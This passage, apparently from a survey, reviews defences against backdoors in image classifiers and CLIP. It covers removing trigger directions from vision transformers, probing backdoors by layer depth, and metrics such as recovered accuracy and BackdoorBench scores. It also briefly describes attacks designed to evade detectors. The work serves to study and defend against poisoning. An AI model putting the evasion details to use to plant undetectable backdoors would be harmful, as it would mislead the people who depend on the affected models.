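| Added to classification token: clean images sent to target class | 59.3 | 62.1 | 89.0 | 67.6 |
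| Added to all tokens: clean images sent to target class | 96.5 | 87.5 | 99.5 | 93.7 |
| Subtracted from classification token: recovered accuracy | 22.8 | 19.7 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| Subtracted from all tokens: recovered accuracy | 70.6 | 39.5 | 51.9 | 53.8 |
| Removed from weights: recovered accuracy | 84.6 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 64.7 |
| Removed from weights: attack success rate | 0.3 | 15.9 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Removed from weights: clean accuracy | 93.9 | 78.0 | 70.4 | 82.0 |

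Correcting only the classification token recovers few labels, probably because the patch tokens still carry traces of the trigger, which attention in later blocks can copy back into the classification token. Removing the trigger direction from the weights prevents this because it affects every token in every block.

The steering figures probably understate what subtraction can achieve. For each network, Karayalçin and colleagues add the share of clean images sent to the target class to the recovered accuracy, and report only the layer where this sum rises most from the layer before. If the sum were 20 points at layer 4, 110 at layer 5, 150 at layer 6 and 160 at layer 7, they would report layer 5, where it jumps by 90 points, even though the sum is highest at layer 7. Ahlers and colleagues report the best of five depths for their known pairs, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

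### Blended triggers and the lost target class

Removing the direction from the weights failed against only one attack, Blended on CIFAR-100. These are the results on CIFAR-100 with 5% of the training data poisoned, again in percent:

| Attack | Attack success rate, before → after | Recovered accuracy after | Clean accuracy after | Target-class images recognised, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
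| BadNets | 78.7 → 0.0 | 80.7 | 81.8 | 91 → 70 |
| Blended | 99.5 → 53.9 | 22.8 | 81.9 | 92 → 81 |
| WaNet | 75.8 → 0.0 | 69.8 | 70.9 | 75 → 14 |
| SSBA | 98.0 → 0.1 | 73.6 | 82.8 | 89 → 74 |
| Bpp | 98.2 → 0.0 | 64.0 | 71.7 | 73 → 38 |
| TrojanNN | 99.7 → 0.0 | 55.7 | 81.6 | 90 → 0 |

The BadNets and WaNet networks in this table fell short of the 90% cut-off, so they don't count towards the averages.

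The Blended trigger is a cartoon figure spread over the whole image, so each patch contains a different part of it. The network may need different features to detect each part, and one direction of 768 numbers might not capture them all. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same method removed Blended backdoors on CIFAR-10.

The last column comes from recall figures in the appendix. They evidently describe the target class, since all of them are whole percentages and CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class. After the removal, the TrojanNN network recognised no clean images of the target class. The attack success rate of zero is therefore much less impressive than it looks, because the network had effectively stopped predicting that class. This barely affects clean accuracy, since the target class is only one of 100.

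The removal can be more selective than that. On Tiny ImageNet with 10% poisoning, the TrojanNN network still classified 88% of target-class images correctly, down from 92%, and the attack success rate fell from 99.8% to 0.8%. But recovered accuracy reached only 43.7%, against a clean accuracy of 74.9%, so the loss of the target class doesn't explain why so many triggered images remain misclassified.

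### Why causing the backdoor is easier than undoing it

Adding the direction to all tokens worked almost as well as the trigger itself, but subtracting it restored only about two thirds as many labels as the networks get right on clean images. Undoing the backdoor is harder than causing it because the result of the subtraction has to favour the right class over 9, 99 or 199 others, and an average shift that doesn't quite match the individual image can easily leave it in the wrong class. An added vector only has to give one class the highest score, which it can do even if it is too long or slightly off.

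Karayalçin and colleagues offer two explanations for the limited recovery. Steering is often very sensitive to its settings, and they did not tune the strength or the combination of layers, because they wanted to analyse the backdoor rather than maximise performance. They also attribute at least part of the gap after weight removal to the trigger's distortion of the image.

Addition was also untuned, so the lack of tuning can explain the difference only if subtraction is more sensitive to tuning. That seems likely, and the team could easily test it with known pairs by choosing the layer and strength on half of the images and measuring recovered accuracy on the other half.

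The results for individual attacks give mixed support to the second explanation. After weight removal, recovered accuracy for WaNet, which bends the image only slightly, was within about one point of clean accuracy on both CIFAR-100 (5% poisoned) and Tiny ImageNet (10% poisoned). For the visible TrojanNN patch, the gaps were 26 and 31 points. But SSBA's gaps were 9 and 17 points, even though its pattern is nearly invisible. A network may be more sensitive than people to such a pattern, or the removal may have left part of its effect. WaNet's gap may also be small because its training data include warped images with their true labels, which train the network to classify warped objects correctly. Running the same triggered images through a network without a backdoor would show how much the distortion alone lowers accuracy.

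Another test would be to subtract each image's own shift, rather than the average shift, from the classification token. If recovered accuracy rose sharply, using the average would have caused the low accuracy. If it stayed near 21%, the trigger's effect would have to be coming back from the patch tokens. Subtracting each image's own shift from all tokens would be pointless because it would recreate the clean activations.

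It would also help to know whether the original class ever ranks first at an intermediate layer. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a way to check this, although it does not involve backdoors. The method applies the network's own final classifier to the classification token at each layer and records the first layer at which the correct class ranks first. It needs no extra internal classifiers, but the final classifier may not suit the activations of early layers.

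### Pushing triggered images away from the attacker's label

Karayalçin and colleagues also modified the image's pixels with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in small steps to move the network's prediction away from its current label. They allowed 15 steps and limited the change in each colour value to 8/255 of the full range, or about 3%. The procedure uses neither the trigger nor the original class.

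For six of the seven attacks on CIFAR-100, about 18% to 33% of triggered images ended up in their original class. Picking one of the 99 other classes at random would be right about 1% of the time, so the networks retain some information about the original class. For the seventh attack, TrojanNN, the main text gives 35% to 48%, but the counts in the appendix imply only 5% to 11%. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, the share was between 60% and 71% for BadNets, Blended, WaNet and SSBA.

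In the later layers, these pixel changes moved the classification token strongly against the trigger direction. The same was true of many images that ended up in a wrong class, and the team found no significant difference between the two groups overall. Reversing the shift along the trigger direction is therefore not enough to restore the label, at least when the same change also disturbs the rest of the image. PGD would also push correctly classified clean images away from their labels, so a defender using it for recovery would first have to know which images carry a trigger.

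### Patch triggers and distributed triggers

How the direction behaves across layers depends on the trigger. BadNets and TrojanNN always put the same patch in the same place, and Blended always uses the same full-size pattern. For all three, adding the all-token direction works best in the earliest layers. This is weak evidence about the network's internal workings, because the step that turns image patches into tokens is linear, like the first convolution in the FIRE tests.

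The direction for the classification token has almost no effect in those early layers. Its effect then rises sharply within two or three layers, which suggests that the trigger information reaches the classification token there.

WaNet, Bpp and the input-dependent attack change each image differently, and adding one fixed vector to all tokens in the early layers is less effective than using their real triggers. Trigger information reaches the classification token earlier for the faint, distributed triggers of WaNet, SSBA and Bpp than for fixed triggers. For SSBA, it began to increase there around layer 5 or 6 on all three datasets. Karayalçin and colleagues' explanation is that the network can detect a faint disturbance across the whole image in each token separately, whereas for a fixed pattern it must detect particular features in particular places.

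The team checked these patterns on two other transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S, which they fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet with 10% of the data poisoned. Swin-S has no classification token, so they used the average of all tokens. With BadNets, the all-token direction again worked from the earliest layers, and the single-token direction worked only in the last few. With WaNet, the all-token direction began to work a few layers in, and the single-token direction around the middle. These results support the difference between patches and warps, but they cover only two attacks and one dataset.

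### Working without the trigger

As Karayalçin and colleagues state, the method is an analysis and not a defence, because it requires the real trigger. To use weight removal in practice, a defender would first have to reconstruct the trigger.

The team proposes a check that needs neither the trigger nor any images. It measures how strongly the weights in the early layers align with the final classifier's weights for each class, and flags any class whose alignment stands out. The check easily detects WaNet and Bpp and identifies their target class, but SSBA is borderline, and it misses patch triggers completely.

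Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues combined a similar subtraction with a reconstructed trigger in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025). They worked on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and looked for a direction in the weights rather than in the activations. They train the backdoored network a little further on triggered images labelled with the target class, which strengthens the backdoor. If θ_b are the weights before this step and θ_{b+t} the weights after it, the cleaned network has the weights

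θ_b − α(θ_{b+t} − θ_b)

The strength α is chosen by trying several values on a validation set. With the real trigger and 2,000 triggered images, the method reduced attack success rates from at least 91% to at most 2% on three datasets, including ImageNet-1K. The networks kept 95% to 99% of their clean accuracy.

To work without the real trigger, Abdelraheem and colleagues used one reconstructed by an existing method, DECREE. In the smaller of two CLIP models, the attack success rate fell below 1% for BadNets, Blended and WaNet, while clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K fell from about 61% to between 56% and 60%. In the larger model, the BadNets trigger still worked on 15% of images. They could not apply the method to BadCLIP, a patch optimized for CLIP, because DECREE does not detect that backdoor. The real trigger kept getting weaker as they raised α beyond the point where the reconstructed one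 had stopped working, so they continued for about ten more steps, as long as clean accuracy stayed above a set limit. They report how often the model predicts the target class, but not how often it goes back to predicting the original class.

*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) repairs CLIP with the same kind of method as Neural Cleanse, fine-tuning the model with a reconstructed trigger. This reduced the attack success rate to below 10%. *InverTune* (2025) also starts from a reconstructed trigger but retrains only the neurons that the trigger affects most, to preserve the rest of the model.

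Chen, Dong and colleagues avoid reconstruction in *The Platonic Defense* (2026). They protect image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. The defender runs each image through the suspect encoder and several trusted ones. A separate network, trained on clean images, removes noise from the suspect encoder's output, using the trusted outputs as a guide. If a truck image with the trigger produces a suspect output typical of dogs, the trusted outputs are still typical of trucks, and the network can move the suspect output back towards one that matches them. A classifier trained on the suspect encoder's outputs can then use the corrected output without retraining.

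This could restore original labels even if the suspect encoder had discarded all information about the truck, because the trusted encoders supply it. Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, mismatched outputs receive a higher suspicion score on average. In the proof, a mismatch means the suspect encoder's output for one image paired with the trusted encoders' outputs for an unrelated image. A triggered truck image that the suspect encoder places among the dogs resembles such a pair, but the mismatch would be smaller if the attacker chose a target class close to trucks.

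## The depth at which a trigger takes over

Most of the recovery methods described so far rely on the original class still being readable somewhere inside the network, but the results differ on where. Kaya and colleagues' internal classifiers did best before the last layers, the Gaussian mixtures in *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks* did best at the penultimate layer, and the best depth for Ahlers and colleagues' subtraction varied by attack. Much of the difference comes from treating three separate questions as one.

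### Three questions about depth

- At which layer does the network first encode the trigger, so that its activations differ consistently between triggered and clean images?
- At which layer does the trigger change the prediction, so that a classifier trained on clean images would choose the target class?
- At which layer can the original class no longer be read, because triggered frogs and triggered deer, say, produce indistinguishable activations?

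Suppose an image of a frog carries a white square and the target class is "automobile". A filter in layer 1 responds to the square. Internal classifiers predict "frog" up to layer 8 and "automobile" from layer 9. The final scores are 0.98 for "automobile", 0.015 for "frog" and less than 0.001 for every other class. The network encodes the trigger at layer 1 and changes its prediction at layer 9, but the original class can still be read from the final scores, where it ranks second.

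In a plain chain of layers, each layer computes its output only from the previous layer's output, so information about the original class can't increase with depth. It can become easier to extract, because later layers separate the classes more clearly. If a method recovers more labels at a deeper layer, the earlier layer must also have contained the information, in a form the method couldn't use. This reasoning may not hold for single convolutions in a ResNet, where shortcut connections carry activations around some layers, because a convolution's output may leave out what the shortcut carries.

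A trigger that the network encodes in its early layers may not change the prediction until later ones. This happened with fixed patches in the vision transformers that Karayalçin and colleagues studied. After a trigger had reached the classification token, subtracting its direction from that token often restored more labels when done at deeper layers. The researchers suggest that the subtraction may only stop the network from predicting the target class. If so, the original class must still have ranked first among the remaining classes, so information about it had survived.

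### The critical layer

In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li compared triggered images with clean images of the target class at every layer. For each layer, they averaged the activations of some clean target-class images and measured the cosine similarity between this average and the activations of other images that the network assigned to the target class. The study covered six attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, each with a ResNet-18 and a MobileNetV2, a small network for mobile devices.

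In the second half of the network, the clean images moved towards the centroid before the triggered ones did. The gap between the two groups was largest at what the team calls the critical layer. With BadNets on GTSRB, the gap had almost closed by the last layer before the classifier, which is the layer that most existing detectors use.

A defender can locate the critical layer approximately without any triggered images. For each class, the defender computes the average similarity of clean images to their class centroid at each layer in the second half of the network, and finds the layer where this average rises most from the previous layer. The team calls this the layer of interest. The critical layer was either this layer or one of the two before it in every case except WaNet on GTSRB with MobileNetV2, where the gap was still visible in one of those three layers.

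The detector adds up an image's similarities at these three layers and flags the image if the sum is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the clean average. Suppose clean images of a class have average similarities of 0.60, 0.63, 0.70, 0.74, 0.90 and 0.95 at layers 5 to 10. The largest rise is at layer 9, so the detector uses layers 7 to 9, where the average sum is 2.34. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the threshold is 2.09. A triggered image with similarities of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.75 has a sum of 1.80, so the detector flags it, although its similarity at layer 10 might be 0.94, close to the clean average of 0.95.

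On average, the detector caught 98.1% of triggered inputs on CIFAR-10 and flagged 1.3% of clean images. On GTSRB, it caught practically all of them and flagged 5.9% of clean images. The choice of layers was decisive. For BadNets on GTSRB, the same method caught 99.99% of triggered inputs at the selected layers and 1.31% at the last layer before the classifier. The team also tested individual layers of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 against two attacks. The table gives the share of triggered inputs detected, in percent:

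| Attack | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 0.01 | 0.00 | 68.82 | 98.08 | 59.82 | 0.00 |
| Input-dependent (IAD) | 61.09 | 78.65 | 88.81 | 99.65 | 99.10 | 2.36 |

The collapse at layer 10 is unsurprising because that layer apparently computes the class scores. The network may already have encoded the WaNet warp at layers 5 and 6, despite the near-zero values there. The test compares a triggered frog with clean automobiles, and in early layers even a clean frog may not look very different from an automobile.

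For the same reason, identifying the critical layer doesn't directly answer any of the three questions. A triggered frog's activations may be far from those of automobiles because they still resemble those of frogs, or because the trigger makes them unlike those of either class. Jebreel and colleagues favour the explanation that the trigger has not yet taken effect, but they measured similarity only to the target class. Telling these possibilities apart would also require measuring similarity to the original class.

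*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that, for all attacks tested except the input-dependent attack and Bpp, triggered images resembled clean target-class images less at the 13th and 17th layers than at earlier ones. This suggests that triggers often lead to the target label through activations of their own, rather than by reproducing those of clean target-class images.

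An attacker could train the network to close the gap at every layer. When Jebreel and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10, the detector still caught 94.2% of triggered inputs, and clean accuracy was 90.3%. A slightly stronger setting cut detection to 24.2% but also lowered clean accuracy to 80.0%, which a customer would probably notice.

### Why the methods disagree

Kaya and colleagues' internal classifiers choose among all ten classes, including the target class, "dog". The fall in correct predictions after the fourth classifier therefore shows that "dog" overtakes the original class, but not that information about the original class has disappeared. Removing "dog" from the sixth classifier's options and counting how often the original class then ranks first would test this, but they do not report doing so.

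The Gaussian mixtures test whether the original class is still readable. They model images that already carry a reconstructed trigger, so they only need to separate, for example, triggered frogs from triggered deer, however strongly the network favours the target class. At the penultimate layer, they identified the original class of most triggered inputs, which means much of the information about that class survived the change of prediction. The subtraction by Ahlers and colleagues supports this, since it still restored most of the BadNets labels when applied after the last block.

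The mixtures' worse results at earlier layers are harder to explain. One likely reason is that a mixture has to describe all the activations, here from 100 images per class, whereas a trained classifier learns which ones help to separate the classes and can ignore the rest. Pooling may also have contributed. The team reduced each earlier layer to the size of the penultimate one, which is 512 numbers in a standard ResNet-18, or one per filter. Kaya and colleagues kept up to 16 numbers per filter, which preserves some information about position.

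These explanations can't be complete, because the drop also depended on the trigger. With one poisoned class, recovered accuracy was 10 points lower at the fourth-last convolution than at the penultimate layer for the white box, 15 points lower for the single pixel and 30 points lower for the chessboard. The chessboard covers the whole image, so averaging over positions can't dilute it as it might dilute a box in one corner. But accuracy dropped more for the single pixel than for the larger box, so trigger size alone doesn't predict the drop.

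The comparison also covers only a small part of the network. A ResNet-18 has 17 convolutions along its main path, so even the fourth-last is in the final quarter. The mixtures were never tried in the middle of the network, near the depth where Kaya and colleagues got their best result. To settle the matter, someone would have to apply both methods to the same layers of the same backdoored network.

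Ahlers and colleagues think the best depth for repair depends on how complex the trigger is. In their view, simple patterns cause a consistent shift in early layers, while more structured triggers do so only deeper in the network. Later layers also discard image content, so repair should work best at the earliest depth where the shift is stable. This explanation fits WaNet and the input-dependent attack, which needed deeper repairs. A trigger's size seems to matter less than whether it changes every image in the same way, because early repair worked for both the small BadNets patch and the Blended pattern, which covers the whole image. But nobody has measured complexity independently of the repair results, so the explanation can't yet predict the best depth for a new trigger.

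### Activations from the middle of the network

In *BeniFul*, Li, Zhang and Ma (2024) trained a variational autoencoder on the activations of clean images at one fixed position in a ResNet-34, between the third and fourth blocks. The autoencoder compresses its input into 64 numbers and rebuilds the input from them. Because it was trained only on clean activations, it should rebuild triggered ones poorly.

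For each new image, the defender runs the rest of the network once on the original activations and once on the rebuilt ones. The image counts as triggered if the two labels differ and the rebuilding error exceeds a threshold set on clean images. Across five attacks, the average AUROC was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.95 on Tiny ImageNet. The method requires 15% of the training set as clean data, which is 7,500 images for CIFAR-10, compared with 500 for Orion.

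The label predicted from the rebuilt activations could also serve as the recovered label if rebuilding removes the trigger's effect and keeps the evidence for the original class. Li, Zhang and Ma use this label only for detection and do not report how often it is correct.

BeniFul also repairs the network by fine-tuning it on clean images, using the usual classification loss plus a term that pushes middle activations away from those of the backdoored original. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the average attack success rate from 99.2% to 4.7% and clean accuracy from 93.6% to 91.4%. The paper again does not report recovered accuracy.

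Another of their experiments compares how robust the two kinds of evidence are late in the network. In backdoored ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-100, they set a random share of the fourth block's outputs to zero:

| Outputs removed | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate, BadNets | Attack success rate, WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| 80% | 65.6% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
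| 95% | 33.4% | 94.3% | 90.8% |

The backdoor survived the random loss of 95% of activations, although this damage made the network misclassify two thirds of clean images. Many activations in the last block probably carry the trigger's signal, because a signal confined to a few would rarely survive such a loss. The result therefore seems to conflict with Li, Zhang and Ma's conclusion that triggered inputs have sparse features. Gu and colleagues had found only three groups of trigger neurons in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign networks, so the number of activations that carry the signal may vary between networks.

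### Shallow and deep capture

The depth at which a network learns a trigger also varies. Guan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Neural Networks with Neural Networks*, found that either the shallow or the deep layers may capture the poisoned images. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* finds poisoned images by the rapid fall in their loss. Guan, Sun and colleagues attribute this fall to synchronization, their term for the similarity between poisoned images at different layers, and report that its degree depends on which layers capture the images. They then designed an attack that relies on deep layers to evade defences that look for a rapid fall.

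Zhu, Wang and colleagues optimized triggers so that their shortcut would not learn them. In the network used for the optimization, these triggers succeeded 99.8% of the time through the main branch and 55.6% through the shortcut. The effect did not carry over to a newly trained network, so the depth at which a trigger takes over depends on the training run as well as the trigger, and a defender can't reliably infer it from what the trigger looks like.

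Some published backdoors, including one by Dong and colleagues, sit in the shallow layers, so in some networks the early outputs are the compromised ones.

### What to check before trusting an early output

A defender should first measure each early output's accuracy on clean images that weren't used to train the internal classifiers. This shows whether the output is accurate enough to use, but it can't rule out a backdoor, because a compromised early output can also be accurate on clean images.

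To look for a backdoor there, the defender could run a trigger search like Neural Cleanse on each early output separately, as well as on the final one. Finding a trigger would be a warning. Because such searches miss many triggers, failing to find one would be weaker evidence that there is no backdoor.

If the search finds a trigger, the defender can stamp it on clean images and count how many keep their original class at each depth and how many move to the target class. If four successive outputs kept 70%, 86%, 61% and 15% of the original labels, the second would be the best place to stop for this trigger. But a search against the final output only looks for a pattern that changes the final label, so the reconstructed trigger may take effect at a different depth from the real one.

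Disagreement between an early output and the final one can't replace these checks, because it can occur whichever one the attacker has compromised.

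## How recovery is measured against clean accuracy

On triggered CIFAR-10 images, early exits gave the right label 84% of the time, Orion's vote 80%, and FIRE 86% on the tenth flagged image. These figures are not directly comparable because the networks differ in clean accuracy, the early-exit test apparently included pictures of the target class, and the Orion and FIRE figures may exclude triggered images that a detector misses.

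### Gap, ratio and share regained

Clean accuracy, the baseline for recovered accuracy, varies between networks even on the same dataset. In tests by Wu and colleagues, unpoisoned networks correctly classified between 45% (VGG-19) and 77% (ViT-B/16) of clean Tiny ImageNet images.

Let C be the backdoored network's clean accuracy without a defence, R₀ its recovered accuracy without a defence, and R₁ its recovered accuracy with one. Three simple summaries compare them:

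- gap = C − R₁
- ratio = R₁ / C
- share regained = (R₁ − R₀) / (C − R₀)

The gap is clean accuracy minus recovered accuracy, which gives the extra errors per hundred triggered images. The ratio is recovered accuracy divided by clean accuracy. The share regained is the fraction of the accuracy lost to the trigger that the defence restores. For the early exits that Kaya and colleagues tested, clean accuracy is 92%, and accuracy on triggered images is 12% without the defence and 84% with it. The gap is therefore 92 − 84 = 8 points, the ratio is 84/92 = 91%, and the share regained is (84 − 12)/(92 − 12) = 90%.

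The table also includes Ahlers and colleagues' results for FIRE on a stream of flagged images, and results from *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* for removing the trigger direction from the weights. Accuracies are in percent, and the gap is in percentage points.

| Case | C | R₀ | R₁ | Gap | Ratio | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early exits, CIFAR-10 | 92 | 12 | 84 | 8 | 91% | 90% |
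| FIRE, BadNets on CIFAR-10, first image | 91.86 | 5.27 | 22.56 | 69.3 | 25% | 20% |
| FIRE, BadNets on CIFAR-10, tenth image | 91.86 | 5.27 | 86.22 | 5.6 | 94% | 93% |
| FIRE, Blind on GTSRB, tenth image | 57.33 | 41.23 | 49.01 | 8.3 | 85% | 48% |
| Weight removal, CIFAR-10 | 95.4 | 2.3 | 84.6 | 10.8 | 89% | 88% |
| Weight removal, Tiny ImageNet | 70.7 | 0.8 | 56.4 | 14.3 | 80% | 80% |

When an attack nearly always succeeds, R₀ is close to zero, and the ratio and the share regained are almost equal. They differ more when the attack is weak. The Blind attack on GTSRB left 41% of triggered images correctly classified. FIRE's gap of 8.3 points therefore looks about as good as the early-exit result, although FIRE undid only half of the damage. On the first image of that stream, recovered accuracy fell to 21.88%, and the share regained was −120%. The share regained becomes very unstable as R₀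 approaches C.

All three summaries also depend on which clean accuracy is used. Kaya and colleagues report the accuracy of the undefended network, as do Ahlers and colleagues. *BDFirewall* (2025), which describes a defence that purifies images before classification, defines clean accuracy as the accuracy on clean images after purification. Under this definition, a defence can shrink the gap by lowering accuracy on clean images. For the activation correction by Li, Xiang and colleagues on ImageNette, the gap is zero when measured against clean accuracy after the correction, but 6.9 points when measured against clean accuracy before it. Using the undefended network's clean accuracy for C and reporting the loss of accuracy on clean images separately avoids this problem.

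### One quantity, several names

To calculate these summaries, a reader has to find the column for recovered accuracy. Several papers, including *BDFirewall* and the one by Ahlers and colleagues, label it PA, for "poisoned accuracy". *NT-ML* (2025), a paper on training a clean network from poisoned data, also uses PA and describes it as an indicator that other works rarely use.

In the appendix to the Orion paper, Huang and colleagues use PA to mean accuracy on clean data. Their table gives the BadNets network an attack success rate of 97.94% and a PA of 91.34%. A reader who took PA to mean poisoned accuracy would wrongly conclude that the backdoored network still classified most triggered images correctly.

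Abad and colleagues list inconsistent names among the field's open problems. In their review, about 65% of the defence papers from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences report attack success rates, but only about 48% and 39% report clean accuracy. Most of the papers do not discuss how the defence affects a network without a backdoor, although a defender usually can't tell beforehand whether a network has one.

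### Pictures that already belong to the target class

In the early-exit experiment, 12% of the answers were correct and 98% were "dog". These figures add up to more than 100% because the test included real dogs, for which "dog" was the correct answer.

Suppose Kaya and colleagues used the whole CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, including 1,000 dogs. The 1,200 correct answers and 9,800 "dog" labels add up to 11,000. Each of the 9,000 other images adds at most one to this total, because a "dog" label on it would be wrong. Each dog adds two if the network labels it "dog" and nothing otherwise, so the total reaches 11,000 only if all 1,000 dogs get that label. Rounding in the published percentages lowers this minimum to 950.

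With early exits, 84% of the answers were correct and 17% were "dog", which adds up to only 101%. The number of dogs labelled "dog" could then lie anywhere between 550 and 1,000:

| Images | Without early exits | With early exits, all dogs labelled "dog" | With early exits, only 550 dogs labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs labelled "dog" | 1,000 | 1,000 | 550 |
| Other images labelled "dog" | 8,800 | 700 | 1,150 |
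| Other images labelled correctly | 200 | 7,400 | 7,850 |
| Other images given another wrong label | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| Recovered accuracy | 2.2% | 82.2% | 87.2% |
| Attack success rate | 97.8% | 7.8% | 12.8% |

The last column is very unlikely, because early exits would have to mislabel almost half of the dogs while giving every other image either its true label or "dog". The middle column is probably close to the truth, because the trigger pushes images towards "dog" and most dogs should keep that label. The recovered accuracy was therefore about 82% and the attack success rate about 8%.

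With these figures, the gap grows from 8 to about 10 points, and the ratio and the share regained are both 89%. The 92% clean accuracy still includes dogs, but removing them can't change it much. If the network recognised 80% to 100% of clean dogs, its accuracy on the other nine classes was between 91.1% and 93.3%.

Including target-class images in the test inflates recovered accuracy most for weak defences. If these images make up a share s of the test and are all classified correctly, including them raises recovered accuracy from R to s + (1 − s)R, an increase of s(1 − R). On CIFAR-10, that adds 9.8 points to the undefended network's 2.2% but only 1.8 points to the 82.2% with early exits. The increase is small when there are many equally common classes, and can't exceed one point on CIFAR-100 or half a point on Tiny ImageNet.

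Some papers' definitions specify whether the test includes images from the target class. Xu and colleagues calculate the attack success rate only over images whose true class is not the target. The definitions in *NT-ML* and *BDFirewall* refer to poisoned samples without this condition. When a paper doesn't specify this, the result without a defence usually shows whether the target class was included. On CIFAR-10, a strong attack leaves about 10% of predictions correct if it was and close to 0% if it wasn't. Ahlers and colleagues report 0.00% for the FTROJAN attack on the smaller network, so they must have excluded the target class.

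### Images that the detector misses

Orion restores a label only after it has flagged the image. Its recovered accuracy over all triggered inputs is therefore

R₁ = d·r + (1 − d)·u

where d is the share of triggered inputs that the detector flags, r is the share of flagged ones that get their original label back, and u is the share of missed ones that the network already classifies correctly.

For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the detection rate d is 97.8%, so Orion flags 489 of 500 triggered images. If the average recovery of 80% applies only to flagged images and also holds for BadNets individually, Orion restores the correct labels of about 391 images, or 78% of the 500. The 11 unflagged images could raise this to at most 80.4%, if the backdoor failed on all of them and the network classified them correctly. If the 80% already covers all triggered images, it needs no adjustment for detection.

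Here the difference is small because the detector is so good. It would be larger for the blended trigger on Tiny ImageNet, where Orion flagged only 77% of triggered images. Even with a perfect vote, recovered accuracy could hardly exceed 77%, because a missed image would be classified correctly only if the backdoor had failed on it.

The detector's false alarms can also lower accuracy on clean images. Orion's precision and recall on 500 clean and 500 triggered images imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%, which could reduce clean accuracy from 91.3% to 90.8% at worst. Huang and colleagues set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, which could reduce it to 86.3%. The actual loss should be smaller, because the detector is more likely to flag difficult images that the network already misclassifies.

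Ahlers and colleagues' results for FIRE cover only a stream of images that a separate detector has already flagged. If that detector caught 97.8% of triggered inputs, as Orion's does, the 86.22% on the tenth flagged image would correspond to about 84% of all triggered inputs at that point in the stream. Early exits need no such adjustment because the confidence rule applies to every image, which also means it can change the label of any clean image.

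### Why clean accuracy is only an approximate limit

Even a method that removed the backdoor completely might not bring recovered accuracy up to clean accuracy, because the trigger also changes the image. A patch can cover part of the object, and a pattern over the whole image can hide the details that distinguish two similar classes.

The gap can be split with a third measurement. Let B be the accuracy of a network without a backdoor on the same triggered images. Then

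C − R₁ = (C − B) + (B − R₁)

The difference C − B measures the damage to the picture, and B − R₁ measures what the defence has failed to recover. Suppose, as an invented example, that C is 92%, B is 89% and R₁ is 84%. Of the eight-point gap between C and R₁, three points come from the distortion and five from the remaining effect of the backdoor or from errors introduced by the defence. The papers on early exits, Orion and FIRE do not report B. B is also an imperfect reference for WaNet and input-dependent triggers, because their training data include altered images with true labels.

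Recovered accuracy can also exceed clean accuracy. When Ahlers and colleagues subtracted the known trigger direction from a GTSRB network with a BadNets backdoor, they measured 96.49% accuracy on triggered images, compared with 96.05% on clean ones. The gap was −0.44 points, and the share regained was 100.5%.

Such a result could have several causes. The 96.49% is the best result from five depths, and choosing the best depth on the test images favours results that are high partly by chance. The subtraction also removes evidence for the target class, so it may correct images that the network would have mistaken for that class even without a trigger.

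The two percentages also come from slightly different sets of images. The results are consistent with a test of 12,570 triggered images, 60 fewer than the full GTSRB test set, presumably because the target class's 60 images were left out. Leaving them out could explain the whole difference between the percentages only if the network had misclassified nearly all of them when they were clean, which is unlikely because the backdoor biases the network towards that class.

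### BackdoorBench's two combined scores

BackdoorBench calls recovered accuracy "robust accuracy" and gives the rule that it and the attack success rate sum to at most 1. The early-exit numbers show that this rule holds only if the test leaves out the target class. Wu and colleagues published the journal version of the benchmark in August 2025.

Besides the defence effectiveness rating, which ignores recovered accuracy, Wu and colleagues define a score that includes it, the robust improvement rate:

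RIR = [max(0, rise in recovered accuracy) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

For the sine-wave trigger, the correction by Li, Xiang and colleagues has a defence effectiveness rating of 96% but a robust improvement rate of only 64%. A defence that changes nothing has a robust improvement rate of 50%. Wu and colleagues do not list the robust improvement rate among the measures for their own evaluation.

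The robust improvement rate also has weaknesses. It treats any fall in recovered accuracy as no change, so it would not show the harm that FIRE did to the first image in the Blind test on GTSRB. Its highest realistic value also depends on the network. If R₀ is zero and the defence raises recovered accuracy to the clean accuracy C, the score is (C + 1)/2, which is 97% for the benchmark's PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but only 72% for its VGG-19 on Tiny ImageNet.

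The score also gives a point of clean accuracy the same weight as a point of recovered accuracy, as if half of all images carried a trigger. If a share p of images does, a defence reduces the total number of errors only when

p > drop in clean accuracy / (rise in recovered accuracy + drop in clean accuracy)

Removing the trigger direction from the vision transformers on CIFAR-10 raised recovered accuracy by 82.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Removal therefore reduces total errors only if more than about 1.8% of images carry a trigger. A defender might still accept it when triggers are rarer, because an error that an attacker chose, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit, can be much worse than an ordinary one.

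### Logit-Margin Repulsion

Papers on repair usually measure the cost to clean images that is missing from the work on early exits, Orion and FIRE. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, presented a recent example at the CVPR conference in 2026. Their method changes the network's weights so that a trigger has to raise the target class's score much further to change the prediction. It works with logits, the raw class scores before softmax, in three stages:

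1. The defender trains a copy of the network to misclassify a few clean images, until its accuracy is close to chance. This suppresses normal features more than the backdoor, so the class with the highest average log-probability is probably the target class. Yang and colleagues report that this identified the right class in all their tests.
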